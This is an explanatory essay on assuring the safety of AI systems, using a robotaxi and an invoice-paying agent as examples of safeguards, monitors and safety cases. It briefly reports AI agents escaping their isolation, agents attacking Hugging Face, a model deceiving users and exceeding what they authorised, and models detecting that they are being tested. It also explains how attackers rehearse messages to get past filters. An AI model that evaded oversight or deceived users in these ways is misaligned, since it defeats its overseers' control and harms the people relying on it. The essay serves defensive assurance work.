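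Forecasts of misuse risk across 90,000 requests, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. For the single worst request, the share was 72% across all the sample sizes tested. The method underestimated that request's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Accuracy within a factor of ten is enough to warn a developer that a problem will appear after release, but not to show that a system meets a strict limit. The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt.

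*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One method it covers divides a rare event into stages. If each of eight stages has a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁸, but each stage is common enough to measure. The paper also finds that assuming independence between a model's internal activations mostly leads to overestimates for rare events. Overestimates are the less harmful error in a safety analysis, although they could lead a company to reject an acceptable model. The paper proposes a scoring rule that can be adjusted to weight underestimates and overestimates differently.

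### What simulation adds

A simulator can produce dangerous situations that would be rare on a real street or unethical to stage there. It also allows a version of importance sampling, in which engineers make simulated pedestrians step out from behind vans 1,000 times as often as real ones do, then give each resulting collision a weight of one thousandth. A few thousand runs may then provide as much information about this hazard as millions of ordinary ones.

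Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results give some information about deaths that the fleet's mileage can't yet provide. But the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't include one like the crash in Tempe, where the automated car's changing classifications played a part. An estimate of the effect on all deaths would also have to count the new crashes that the software causes.

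The simulator's accuracy also limits what the results can show. Suppose a taxi passes a million simulated encounters without a collision. The rule of three gives a bound of three in a million for the simulated street. On a real street, the bound is that figure plus the chance that the simulator differs from reality in a way that hides a collision. If the simulator misrepresents how wet clothing reflects lidar, and this hides a collision in one encounter in 1,000, the bound is about one in 1,000, and running another million simulations would barely lower it.

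The company can check the simulator by repeating real test-track runs in it and comparing the results. To show that the two disagree in fewer than one run in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 matched pairs of runs without a disagreement. This is much less work than millions of real encounters, but it supports only a claim of one in 1,000, and only for the kinds of encounter tested on the track. Engineers cannot stage a collision with a real child, so they use dummies and then have to show that the detector responds to dummies as it does to children.

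A simulation for the invoice agent, made from a copy of the mail system and a fake bank, is cheap to build and can reproduce the software almost exactly. The other parties are harder to reproduce, because simulated suppliers tend to make only the mistakes their designers thought of. The agent may also recognise that it is in a simulation, as two of Anthropic's models did, and behave better or worse than it would in real use. The company can check for this by giving the agent real past e-mails with the bank connection off and comparing its decisions with those it makes in the simulation.

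## Safeguards around the model and when they can be counted

The invoice company can't spend 2,000 years testing how likely its agent is to bankrupt it. But if the bank refuses to transfer more than $250,000 a day from the company's account, and the company can survive losing that much, no single day's errors can bankrupt it, however badly the model performs. The bank's limit is a safeguard, meaning anything outside the model that prevents or limits harm. Analysts rely on safeguards when nobody can show that the model is reliable enough by itself. They also rely on them because engineers can often verify a simple rule more easily than a neural network.

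| Safeguard | Taxi | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A program brakes if the planned path crosses anything the lidar reports | A program compares each payment with the purchase order |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | The taxi slows down if camera images differ too much from the training images | The payment software holds invoices with a layout the agent has never processed |
| Plausibility check | A program questions a report that a pedestrian moved 20 metres in a tenth of a second | A program holds an invoice for ten times the supplier's usual amount |
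| Limit on actions | The taxi can't exceed 20 km/h beside parked vans | The agent can't edit the list of confirmed accounts |
| Redundancy | A second brake circuit works if the first one leaks | A second model reads the bank details separately |
| Fallback to a safe state | The taxi pulls over and stops | All payments wait |

A limit works even against errors that nobody foresaw because, unlike a monitor, it doesn't have to detect that something is wrong. But it lets through everything below the threshold. If the company pays out $200,000 on an ordinary day, the bank's limit of $250,000 a day still leaves $50,000 for a thief, and more on a quiet day. A theft that goes unnoticed from Friday evening until Monday morning may use up several days' limits. The company could add a limit of $5,000 a day on accounts less than a month old, though a thief who knew about it could wait a month.

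### Four conditions for counting a safeguard

An analyst can count a safeguard against a particular failure if there is evidence that it meets four conditions:

- *It detects the failure.* Engineers often test monitors by introducing faults on purpose. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for removing debris from space, whose monitors detected such faults. But engineers can introduce only faults they have thought of, and a monitor for a trained model also has to catch the errors that the model really makes.
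- *It acts in time.* The taxi needs 16 metres to stop from 40 km/h. A monitor that finds a missed pedestrian 12 metres ahead can cut the impact speed to about 25 km/h, but it can't prevent the collision.
- *It does not fail together with the model.* Low sun that blinds the pedestrian detector may also blind a monitor that uses the same camera.
- *It survives an attacker who knows about it.* If the company holds every payment above $10,000, a thief who knows this will send five invoices for $9,900.

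If the bank enforces a limit automatically, that limit meets the detection condition almost by definition. A human reviewer is also a safeguard, but counts only if the reviewer has enough time, information, authority and skill.

### When the model and the monitor fail together

Suppose the taxi's model misses a pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and its monitor misses one in 1 of every 100. If they fail independently, both miss the pedestrian in 1 of every 100,000 encounters.

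The combined miss rate of a model and its monitor is *e* · *m*, where *e* is the model's error rate and *m* is the share of the model's errors that the monitor also misses. Testing the monitor on pedestrians in general doesn't measure *m*. If the model misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of pedestrians in general, the combined rate is one in 100,000 only if their errors are independent. If the monitor misses 30% of the pedestrians that the model missed, the combined rate is three in 10,000, which is thirty times worse.

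This can happen even if neither program influences the other. Suppose the sun is low in 2% of encounters. The model misses 5% of pedestrians in low sun and none otherwise, so it still misses one in 1,000 on average. The monitor misses 30% in low sun and about 0.4% otherwise, which still averages one in 100. Even if the two fail independently within low-sun encounters, both miss the pedestrian in three in 10,000 of all encounters (0.02 × 0.05 × 0.30).

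A common-cause failure occurs when one event defeats several components that analysts had counted as separate protections. Possible causes include low sun, gaps in training data that two programs share, a power supply that feeds two computers, and a faulty update installed on both. Engineers look for such causes through a dependent failure analysis, in which they list everything that two protections have in common and ask what could disable both.

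Measuring *m* directly requires a lot of testing. By the rule of three, the monitor has to catch 300 model errors in a row to show that it misses at most 1% of them. If the model errs once in 1,000 encounters, collecting 300 errors takes about 300,000 encounters. Testing the model and monitor together to show a combined rate of one in 100,000 would take just as many. Adding a monitor therefore makes the taxi safer but doesn't reduce the testing needed to prove it, unless the company can collect realistic errors faster, for example by driving mainly at sunset or in a simulator. It then has to show that the monitor is no better at catching those errors than the ones in ordinary service.

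### A filter that the thief can rehearse against

Multiplying rates is even less reliable when someone is trying to get past both protections. Suppose the company buys an e-mail filter that blocks 99% of the messages that would mislead its agent. The filter reduces successful attacks by a factor of 100 when thieves send messages they haven't tested against it.

A thief who can rent copies of both the model and the filter will test messages until one gets past both. If one message in 300 misleads the model and the filter blocks 99% of those, the thief needs about 30,000 tests instead of 300. At two cents each, the cost rises from $6 to $600, well within the $5,000 budget in the threat model. The company can count the filter as adding $594 to the cost of an attack, but it can't assume that 99% of thefts will fail.

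The hold on transfers to changed accounts doesn't have this weakness, because it applies whatever the e-mail says.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) surveys the methods and their value as safety evidence. One simple method flags an image when the model gives no class a high probability, for example when a road-sign classifier gives no type of sign more than, say, 60%. But neural networks often give very high probabilities to their answers on unfamiliar inputs. Other methods measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Another approach trains a second network to compress and rebuild familiar images, then flags any image that the network rebuilds badly.

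Some detectors are part of the model they protect. This saves computing time but ties the detector's performance to the model's. Others run as separate programs, which makes them better candidates for independent safeguards, but they may still fail when the model does if they use the same camera image.

Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of how safely the system will operate. A detector that is right 99% of the time may still leave serious hazards. Unfamiliar inputs also aren't necessarily dangerous. The survey gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under a black ceiling, but its neural network may become highly uncertain there.

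Models also make errors on inputs that resemble the training data, because they may have learned some of that data badly. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes 100 dangerous errors, 60 on unfamiliar images and 40 on ordinary-looking ones. A novelty detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar images might catch 57 of the errors and miss the other 43. Its *m* would then be 43%, although its developer could truthfully advertise a miss rate of 5%. In practice *m* could be higher, because novelty detectors are more likely to miss inputs that differ only slightly from the training data, and a slight difference can cause a dangerous error.

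False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images from a camera that takes ten a second, it will raise six false alarms a minute. The taxi could ignore any alarm that lasts less than half a second, but it travels 5.6 metres in that time. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer consider the worst-case running time. A safety engineer would need the worst-case time to show that the detector responds soon enough.

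Test results are also hard to transfer from one system to another. They depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the researchers chose, and one comparison in the survey found no method that was best across all data sets and models. Many of the neural networks involved have no mathematical guarantees. Hodge and colleagues still consider out-of-distribution detection vital for autonomous systems, but as one protection among several. It can also reveal gaps in the training data before a system is used and gradual changes in conditions afterwards.

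For the invoice agent, a novelty detector may help when a supplier sends an invoice in an unfamiliar layout, but it offers little protection against a thief who copies the supplier's usual layout and changes only the account number.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A safe state is a condition the system can move to in which the risk is tolerable. The SAE taxonomy uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the name, the definition doesn't require the risk to be minimal.

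On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one legal and one technical. He advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
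|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the woman in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane. Braking now would avoid her, but the taxi speeds up slightly |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering because something is in the way, although it has stopped reliably recognising a person |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with the woman underneath |
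| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her along |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the taxi is still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the software into a restricted mode, and the taxi slows down |
| 8.8 | It comes to a final stop after dragging her about 20 feet |

The woman survived with serious injuries. Koopman has no doubt that the pullover made them much worse. The technical investigators found no hardware or software fault, so in the terms used here the cause was an insufficiency.

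The pullover was itself a safeguard. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes it as a manoeuvre to minimise safety risks and disruption after a collision. The software could either pull over or keep the taxi stationary. The correct choice depended on identifying what the taxi had hit, and for that the software relied on its tracking of objects just before the impact. But it had lost track of the woman, and the taxi's own body largely hid her from the lidar. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the investigators found that the software had misjudged where she was, which part of the taxi had hit her and where the taxi itself was. The fallback failed partly because of the same weakness in perception that had contributed to the collision.

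Two simpler protections did not need to recognise a person. One made the taxi brake for any object in its path, but it acted too late and reduced the speed by only half a mile an hour before the impact. The other responded to wheel slip, caused by the woman's body resisting the taxi's movement. Without this second protection, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman recommends that a taxi wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, and that it not move until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone underneath. He suggests that Cruise may have chosen to move quickly because people had criticised its stranded taxis for blocking traffic. A short wait does little harm if one taxi needs help, but can cause serious problems if hundreds are waiting at once.

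### Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of requests caused a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

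In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. After more than 96% of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as vehicles.

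SFCTA reports that the stalled vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency staff called the company's hotline 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. An analyst who looked only at the risk to passengers would have missed these consequences, because each stop may have been safe for the people in the taxi.

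The power cut was a common-cause event because hundreds of taxis met difficult junctions at the same time and all depended on the same remote staff. The invented taxi company could not predict the effect on its own 150 taxis from response times on ordinary days, but it can estimate it. Suppose three control-room employees each take half a minute per request, so together they can answer six a minute. On an ordinary day each taxi asks for help once an hour, which is only 2.5 requests a minute. In a power cut, each taxi might need help after every five minutes of driving. At six answers a minute, each taxi gets one every 25 minutes, so it drives for five minutes and then waits for twenty. About 120 of the 150 taxis would be stationary at any time. A fourth employee would reduce this to about 110, and the company would need about fourteen employees to avoid long waits.

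Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its taxis ask for fewer confirmations there. This addresses the cause of the backlog, but if the taxis have to receive the information by radio, it might not reach them in a disaster that also disables the mobile network. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after such a failure, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

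Some taxis also blocked others. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each taxi separately. He wants the SAE definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. He says a taxi that pauses in a lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4.

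### When stopping is not safe

Stopping does not make every system safe. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where satellite positioning doesn't work and a drone may lose its signal. If it then switched off its motors, it would fall, and a damaged drone might start a fire or an explosion. The engineers therefore had to ensure that it could retrace its path and land by itself.

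A fallback of this kind has to keep working until the drone lands. Suppose a drone loses its signal on one flight in 50, and the return system fails once in 200 attempts. The drone would then crash on one flight in 10,000 if the failures are independent. But a rockfall could both cut the signal and block the way back, so the engineers have to consider that case separately. The drone also has to stay within reach of its landing place. With a 20-minute battery and a two-minute reserve, it must turn back after nine minutes.

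The same reasoning applies to the taxi on a railway crossing or in a burning tunnel. The company can give it enough backup power, steering and perception to drive clear after a fault. It can also bar the taxi from entering a crossing unless there is room on the far side. If neither measure makes the risk tolerable, the company should exclude that road from the operating conditions.

### A safe state for the invoice agent

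Paying nothing is a safe state for the invoice agent only until invoices fall due, since a thief gains nothing while the money stays in the company's account. A supplier with 30-day terms may not notice a two-day delay, but one already waiting for an overdue payment may stop delivering. If only the changed accounts are in doubt, the company can hold payments to those accounts and let the others continue.

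Stopping payments also leaves the agent able to e-mail suppliers' bank details to an outsider or alter the records that the company will use when payments resume. A full stop therefore has to block outgoing e-mail and changes to supplier records as well. The bank and the mail server should enforce the stop, because an agent that controlled its own off-switch might get around it, as OpenAI's agents got around their isolation in 2026.

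After a three-day stop, 1,200 invoices will be waiting, and a clerk who rushes through them may approve the false invoice that caused the stop. Suppose 2% of the invoices, or 24, involve changed accounts. The company can release the rest after the usual automatic checks and telephone the suppliers of those 24, which takes four hours at ten minutes a call. Another 200 false requests to change accounts would add more than 33 hours of calls.

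## The safety case and how it is kept valid

The invoice company now has a list of hazards, a threat model, test results and several safeguards. Its directors still have to decide whether these are enough to let the agent pay without approval. A safety case is meant to give them a basis for that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power wrote safety cases long before anyone tried to write one for a trained model.

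### The parts of a case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the three parts that most notations share:

- A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the agent never pays the same invoice twice".
- *Evidence* is a fact that the reader can check, such as a test record.
- An *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim.

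A case also needs *context* for its claims: the software version, the operating conditions and the meaning of words like "acceptable". An *assumption* is a claim made without support.

Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation (CAE), claims are ellipses, arguments are boxes with rounded corners and evidence is a plain rectangle. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses different shapes for much the same things. Its claims are called "goals", its arguments "strategies" and its evidence "solutions", and it has separate symbols for context and assumptions.

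The lines between the boxes are the hardest part to get right. In a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend attaching a *side claim* wherever a claim splits into smaller ones, to explain why the smaller ones are enough. People writing safety cases often leave them out to keep the diagram short.

### A skeleton for the invoice agent

The top claim might be that version 4 of the agent is acceptably safe to pay existing suppliers' invoices without anyone approving each payment. "Acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the company first defines it as losses that average below $50,000 a year and never exceed $250,000 in a day. It then divides the claim into three branches.

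| | Damaging failure | Manipulation | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's own errors cost less than $40,000 a year | A thief with $5,000 and a month to spend can't redirect a payment | No day's losses exceed $250,000, whatever the agent does |
| Argument | Multiply the error rate by the number of invoices and the average loss | Redirecting a payment means changing an account, and the payment software holds such payments until an employee has telephoned the supplier | The bank refuses transfers above the daily limit |
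| Evidence | The agent processed 20,000 past invoices with the bank connection off and chose the wrong account 14 times | Hired testers with the same budget got the agent to change 31 accounts, but the software held every payment | In a trial, the bank refused a transfer that would have brought the day's total to $250,001 |
| Assumption that could sink it | Next year's invoices will resemble last year's | The telephone number in the signed contract still reaches the supplier | The agent can't pay from any other account |

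The number in the first branch comes from the same method as the rule of three. With 14 errors, the 95% upper bound is 21.9 divided by the number of tests, or about 1.1 errors per 1,000 invoices. The company pays 146,000 invoices a year, so it should expect at most 160 wrong payments a year, costing about $32,000 at $200 each.

The second branch depends on the telephone number still belonging to the supplier. If a supplier moves and a thief acquires its old number, the employee will call the thief, who will confirm the new account. The testers' results will still be correct, but they will no longer support the claim.

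Writing out the side claim exposes another gap. The three branches together are supposed to show that the agent is acceptably safe, but none covers the exposure of suppliers' bank details, which the hazard analysis listed as a loss. The company has to add a branch about outgoing e-mail or limit the top claim to financial losses. Errors of $32,000 leave $18,000 a year for theft, and one successful theft costs $40,000, so the case also assumes, without evidence, that thieves with more than $5,000 to spend succeed less than once every two years.

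### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. For the taxi's pedestrian detector, its six stages might go like this:

1. *Scoping.* The engineers take the safety requirements for the whole taxi and decide which of them the detector has to help meet. They also describe the operating conditions and the parts around the detector, such as the lidar and the brakes.
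2. *Requirements for the learned component.* They turn "stop for people in the road" into something measurable, such as no more than five consecutive missed images within 25 metres. They also list the variations in which this must hold, such as rain or a partly hidden pedestrian.
3. *Data management.* They decide what the data must contain and collect three separate sets, one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for the final verification.
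4. *Model learning.* The developers choose a type of model, train it and test it on their own set. They record the reasons for their choices.
5. *Model verification.* People who did not build the model check it against the requirements, using data that the developers have never seen.
6. *Model deployment.* The engineers install the detector in the taxi and test the two together. They check that the taxi tolerates the errors that remain and that the assumptions from the first stage hold on the road.

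At each stage, the engineers produce a piece of the argument by filling in a ready-made pattern with the evidence they have just collected. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method for components that learn by trial and error, using a small vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and unsafe zones. It notes that engineers may have to return to an earlier stage, such as data management if the model fails verification.

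When developers go back to fix a fault that verification found, the engineers need new verification data. Suppose verification reveals that the detector misses children under umbrellas, and the developers add a thousand images of them to the training data. The old verification images can confirm that repair, but they are no longer a fair sample of situations that nobody prepared for, because the developers now know what is in them.

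The invoice company can carry out only part of AMLAS because it bought its model and can't inspect the training data or the developers' choices. Its safety case has to rely on its own requirements, its own tests and the safeguards, which is one reason the strongest branch in the table is about the bank.

### Models that change and models that take orders

The safety case for a conventional aircraft largely stands until the next design change, but Lee and colleagues explain why this is rarely true for AI systems. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it. There is often no agreed correct answer to test against, so evaluators compare the model with the people or software it replaces, even though nobody ever certified them. The provider of a rented model may also update it without telling the company that depends on it.

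Lee and colleagues respond with a vocabulary for kinds of claim, argument and evidence, and templates for combining them. They accept that the categories overlap, but the classification is still useful because different claims fail in different ways. "The payment software never releases an unconfirmed account" is a constraint, which engineers can check in ordinary code. "The agent makes fewer errors than the clerk" is a comparison, and is worthless unless someone has measured the clerk's error rate. "The agent is unable to break into other companies' computers" is about a capability, and may stop being true with the next model. Lee and colleagues cite a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, but since the break-in at Hugging Face, developers of the strongest models would struggle to use it.

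*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers cars that follow instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and text into driving commands, so a passenger can tell the car to overtake or reverse. The passenger may ask for something dangerous, which is a hazard that a conventional driverless car doesn't have.

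Yu and colleagues wrote a safety case for one such system, SimLingo. They listed nine situations, such as waiting at an intersection, changing lanes and reversing, and worked out what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each. They then extended the usual car hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the instruction is harmless. They used the results to fill in two reusable argument patterns, one for the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts suitable ones. The second pattern is needed because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first.

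The safe events carry no risk rating, which seems a mistake. "Stop, there's someone under the car" is a safe instruction, and ignoring it could kill that person. The context of the SimLingo case also severely limits its main claim. The system drives in a simulator with a camera as its sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Even a perfect argument there would be little evidence of safety on a real street, where someone might step out on purpose.

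The invoice agent could use the same pair of patterns, since any e-mail it reads may contain an instruction. Its safety case would need evidence that it ignores a stranger's request to change an account and that it obeys the accounts manager's order to stop.

### Arguments and checklists

A safety case costs more than a checklist, but it requires the company to explain why its evidence shows that the system is safe. An inspector could verify ticks for "hazard analysis", "adversarial testing" and "independent monitor" in an afternoon. However, most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke could have earned the tick for "adversarial testing", because their developers had tested them against old attacks. In a safety case, the developers would have had to explain why resisting last year's attacks shows that a defence will resist a thief who adapts, and no convincing explanation exists.

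Checklists are also based on what went wrong before, so they are less useful for new technology, which has little history. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that many certification schemes depend on detailed conformity with standards, but that for novel systems regulators increasingly specify the required outcome and leave the developer to show how to reach it. The tree also helps when a test turns out to be faulty, because anyone can follow the lines upwards and see which conclusions depended on that test.

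A checklist is better than a safety case for routine precautions that everybody understands. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations because a configuration error had left an internet connection open. Preventing that only requires making someone responsible for checking the connection before every test.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, soon after pausing the training of its most capable models, OpenAI proposed extending safety cases to training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success, and "frontier" refers to the most capable models. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that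 cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are hard to write for models whose abilities are complex and unpredictable.

A system may need a safety case before anyone uses it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and they did real damage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

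The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, they also set out a procedure:

- Another member of the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and gives its own estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
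- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run stops automatically.
- The company keeps a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if a new finding, such as a security hole, may have invalidated the case.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has since introduced safety cases. Models now have to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by employees to public release. The company also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

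In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is right that measures are different from arguments. The company's sandboxes, monitors and vetoes are measures, and a safety case would also have to show how much risk remains when the sandbox has an undiscovered hole and the model detects that it is being monitored. Thezvi would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a barrier stopped it.

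### How a safety case can mislead

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed only the year before. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger that probably caused the fire, fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but wanted them to be short, readable and written by people who know the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

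Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, raised a related objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, which is confirmation bias. She would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysis does. At the invoice company, an employee who has to complete the manipulation branch by Friday will welcome a month without a successful theft and is unlikely to ask for a second month of data.

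A neat diagram can also create more confidence than its parts justify, because a reader who finds each box convincing will probably find the whole case convincing. Suppose a case depends on ten claims, each 95% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are not, it could be as low as 50%.

The chance of a mistake in a safety case can matter more than the risk estimated in it. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a serious loss if the case is sound, *d* the chance that the case contains a serious mistake, and *q* the yearly chance of the loss if it does. The overall chance is then (1 − *d*) · *p* + *d* · *q*. If *p* is one in 10,000 but there is a 5% chance of a mistake that would raise the risk to one in 20, the overall chance is about one in 385, or 26 times the figure in the case. Reducing *p* further would barely change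 this, so the company would do better to look for mistakes in the case.

### Counter-arguments and outside reviewers

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore write the objections into the safety case as *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. If the claim is that a thief can't redirect a payment, a rebutting defeater might be that an employee recently confirmed a new account by replying to the e-mail instead of telephoning. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true. An example is that the hired testers spent nearly the whole month on attachments.

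Whoever writes the case has to answer both objections. The company might change the software so that it releases a payment only after a recorded call, and pay for another month of tests in which the attackers write in the body of the e-mail. The objections and answers stay in the case, where the next reviewer can judge them. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a complete counter-case that tries to refute the claim, which comes close to what Leveson wants. They put their own templates to officials and outside experts, who looked for defeaters at two workshops. They regard turning the remaining doubts into a number as still a research question, and often reviewers can only judge whether the doubts are still significant.

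People who write the objections to their own safety case can choose weak ones. OpenAI's dissenting report partly avoids this because someone else writes it, but that person has the same employer and may have the same blind spots. Yu and colleagues mention that researchers have also begun to generate defeaters with language models. This takes little effort, but if a similar model drafted the case, the objections may miss the same things.

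As well as independence, a reviewer needs access to the evidence, enough time and the freedom to publish an unwelcome result. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had an independent adviser, who endorsed it without properly checking the contractor's work.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their initial work is meant to complement the company's safety cases. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

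- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- No model has attempted it during use within the company.
- The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of reviewers but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had promised outsiders the same access as employees, and these terms fall short of that.

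There is little evidence so far that such measures prevent accidents. Bad test results can lead a developer to abandon a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond what they had authorised. But by Altman's account the model would not have been good for users, which made the decision easier than it would be for a dangerous model that customers loved. The episode also doesn't show whether a dissenting report or an outside reviewer would have found anything the tests missed.

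A company can test its reviewers by planting errors in a copy of the safety case, such as a test run on the wrong version of the model or an assumption that contradicts the contract. If the reviewers find only six out of ten planted errors, the company might well hire a second group.

### When the case expires

A safety case applies to one version of a system, in stated conditions, against attackers with stated abilities. Any of these can change while the document stays the same. The company should therefore decide in advance which events reopen the case:

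| Event | What it affects | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model, or the company changes the agent's instructions or tools | Every test of the agent | Repeat the invoice tests and the attacks before the new version pays anything |
| The company expands abroad, or the number of invoices doubles | The assumption that invoices stay similar, and the time employees have for calls | Test the new kinds of invoice separately and recalculate the losses |
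| Somebody publishes a new attack, or a stronger attacking model appears | The testers' results | Hire testers who use the new method |
| The bank changes the limit, or the company opens another account | The limit on daily losses | Try to exceed the limit again |
| A theft, a near miss or a serious incident at another company with the same agent | Whatever the incident contradicts | Hold the affected payments until someone has found the cause |
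| Six months pass without any of these | Assumptions that nobody has checked since | Review the case anyway |

Some of these events are hard to notice. The company can ask its provider to agree by contract to keep the model's version fixed, so that the company at least knows the date of any update. Growth is gradual, and a procedure that worked for a small operation may fail in a large one, as Waymo's remote confirmations did in the San Francisco power cut. The manipulation branch can become invalid even if nobody at the company changes anything, as the swarm attacks on Gemini 4 Argon showed.

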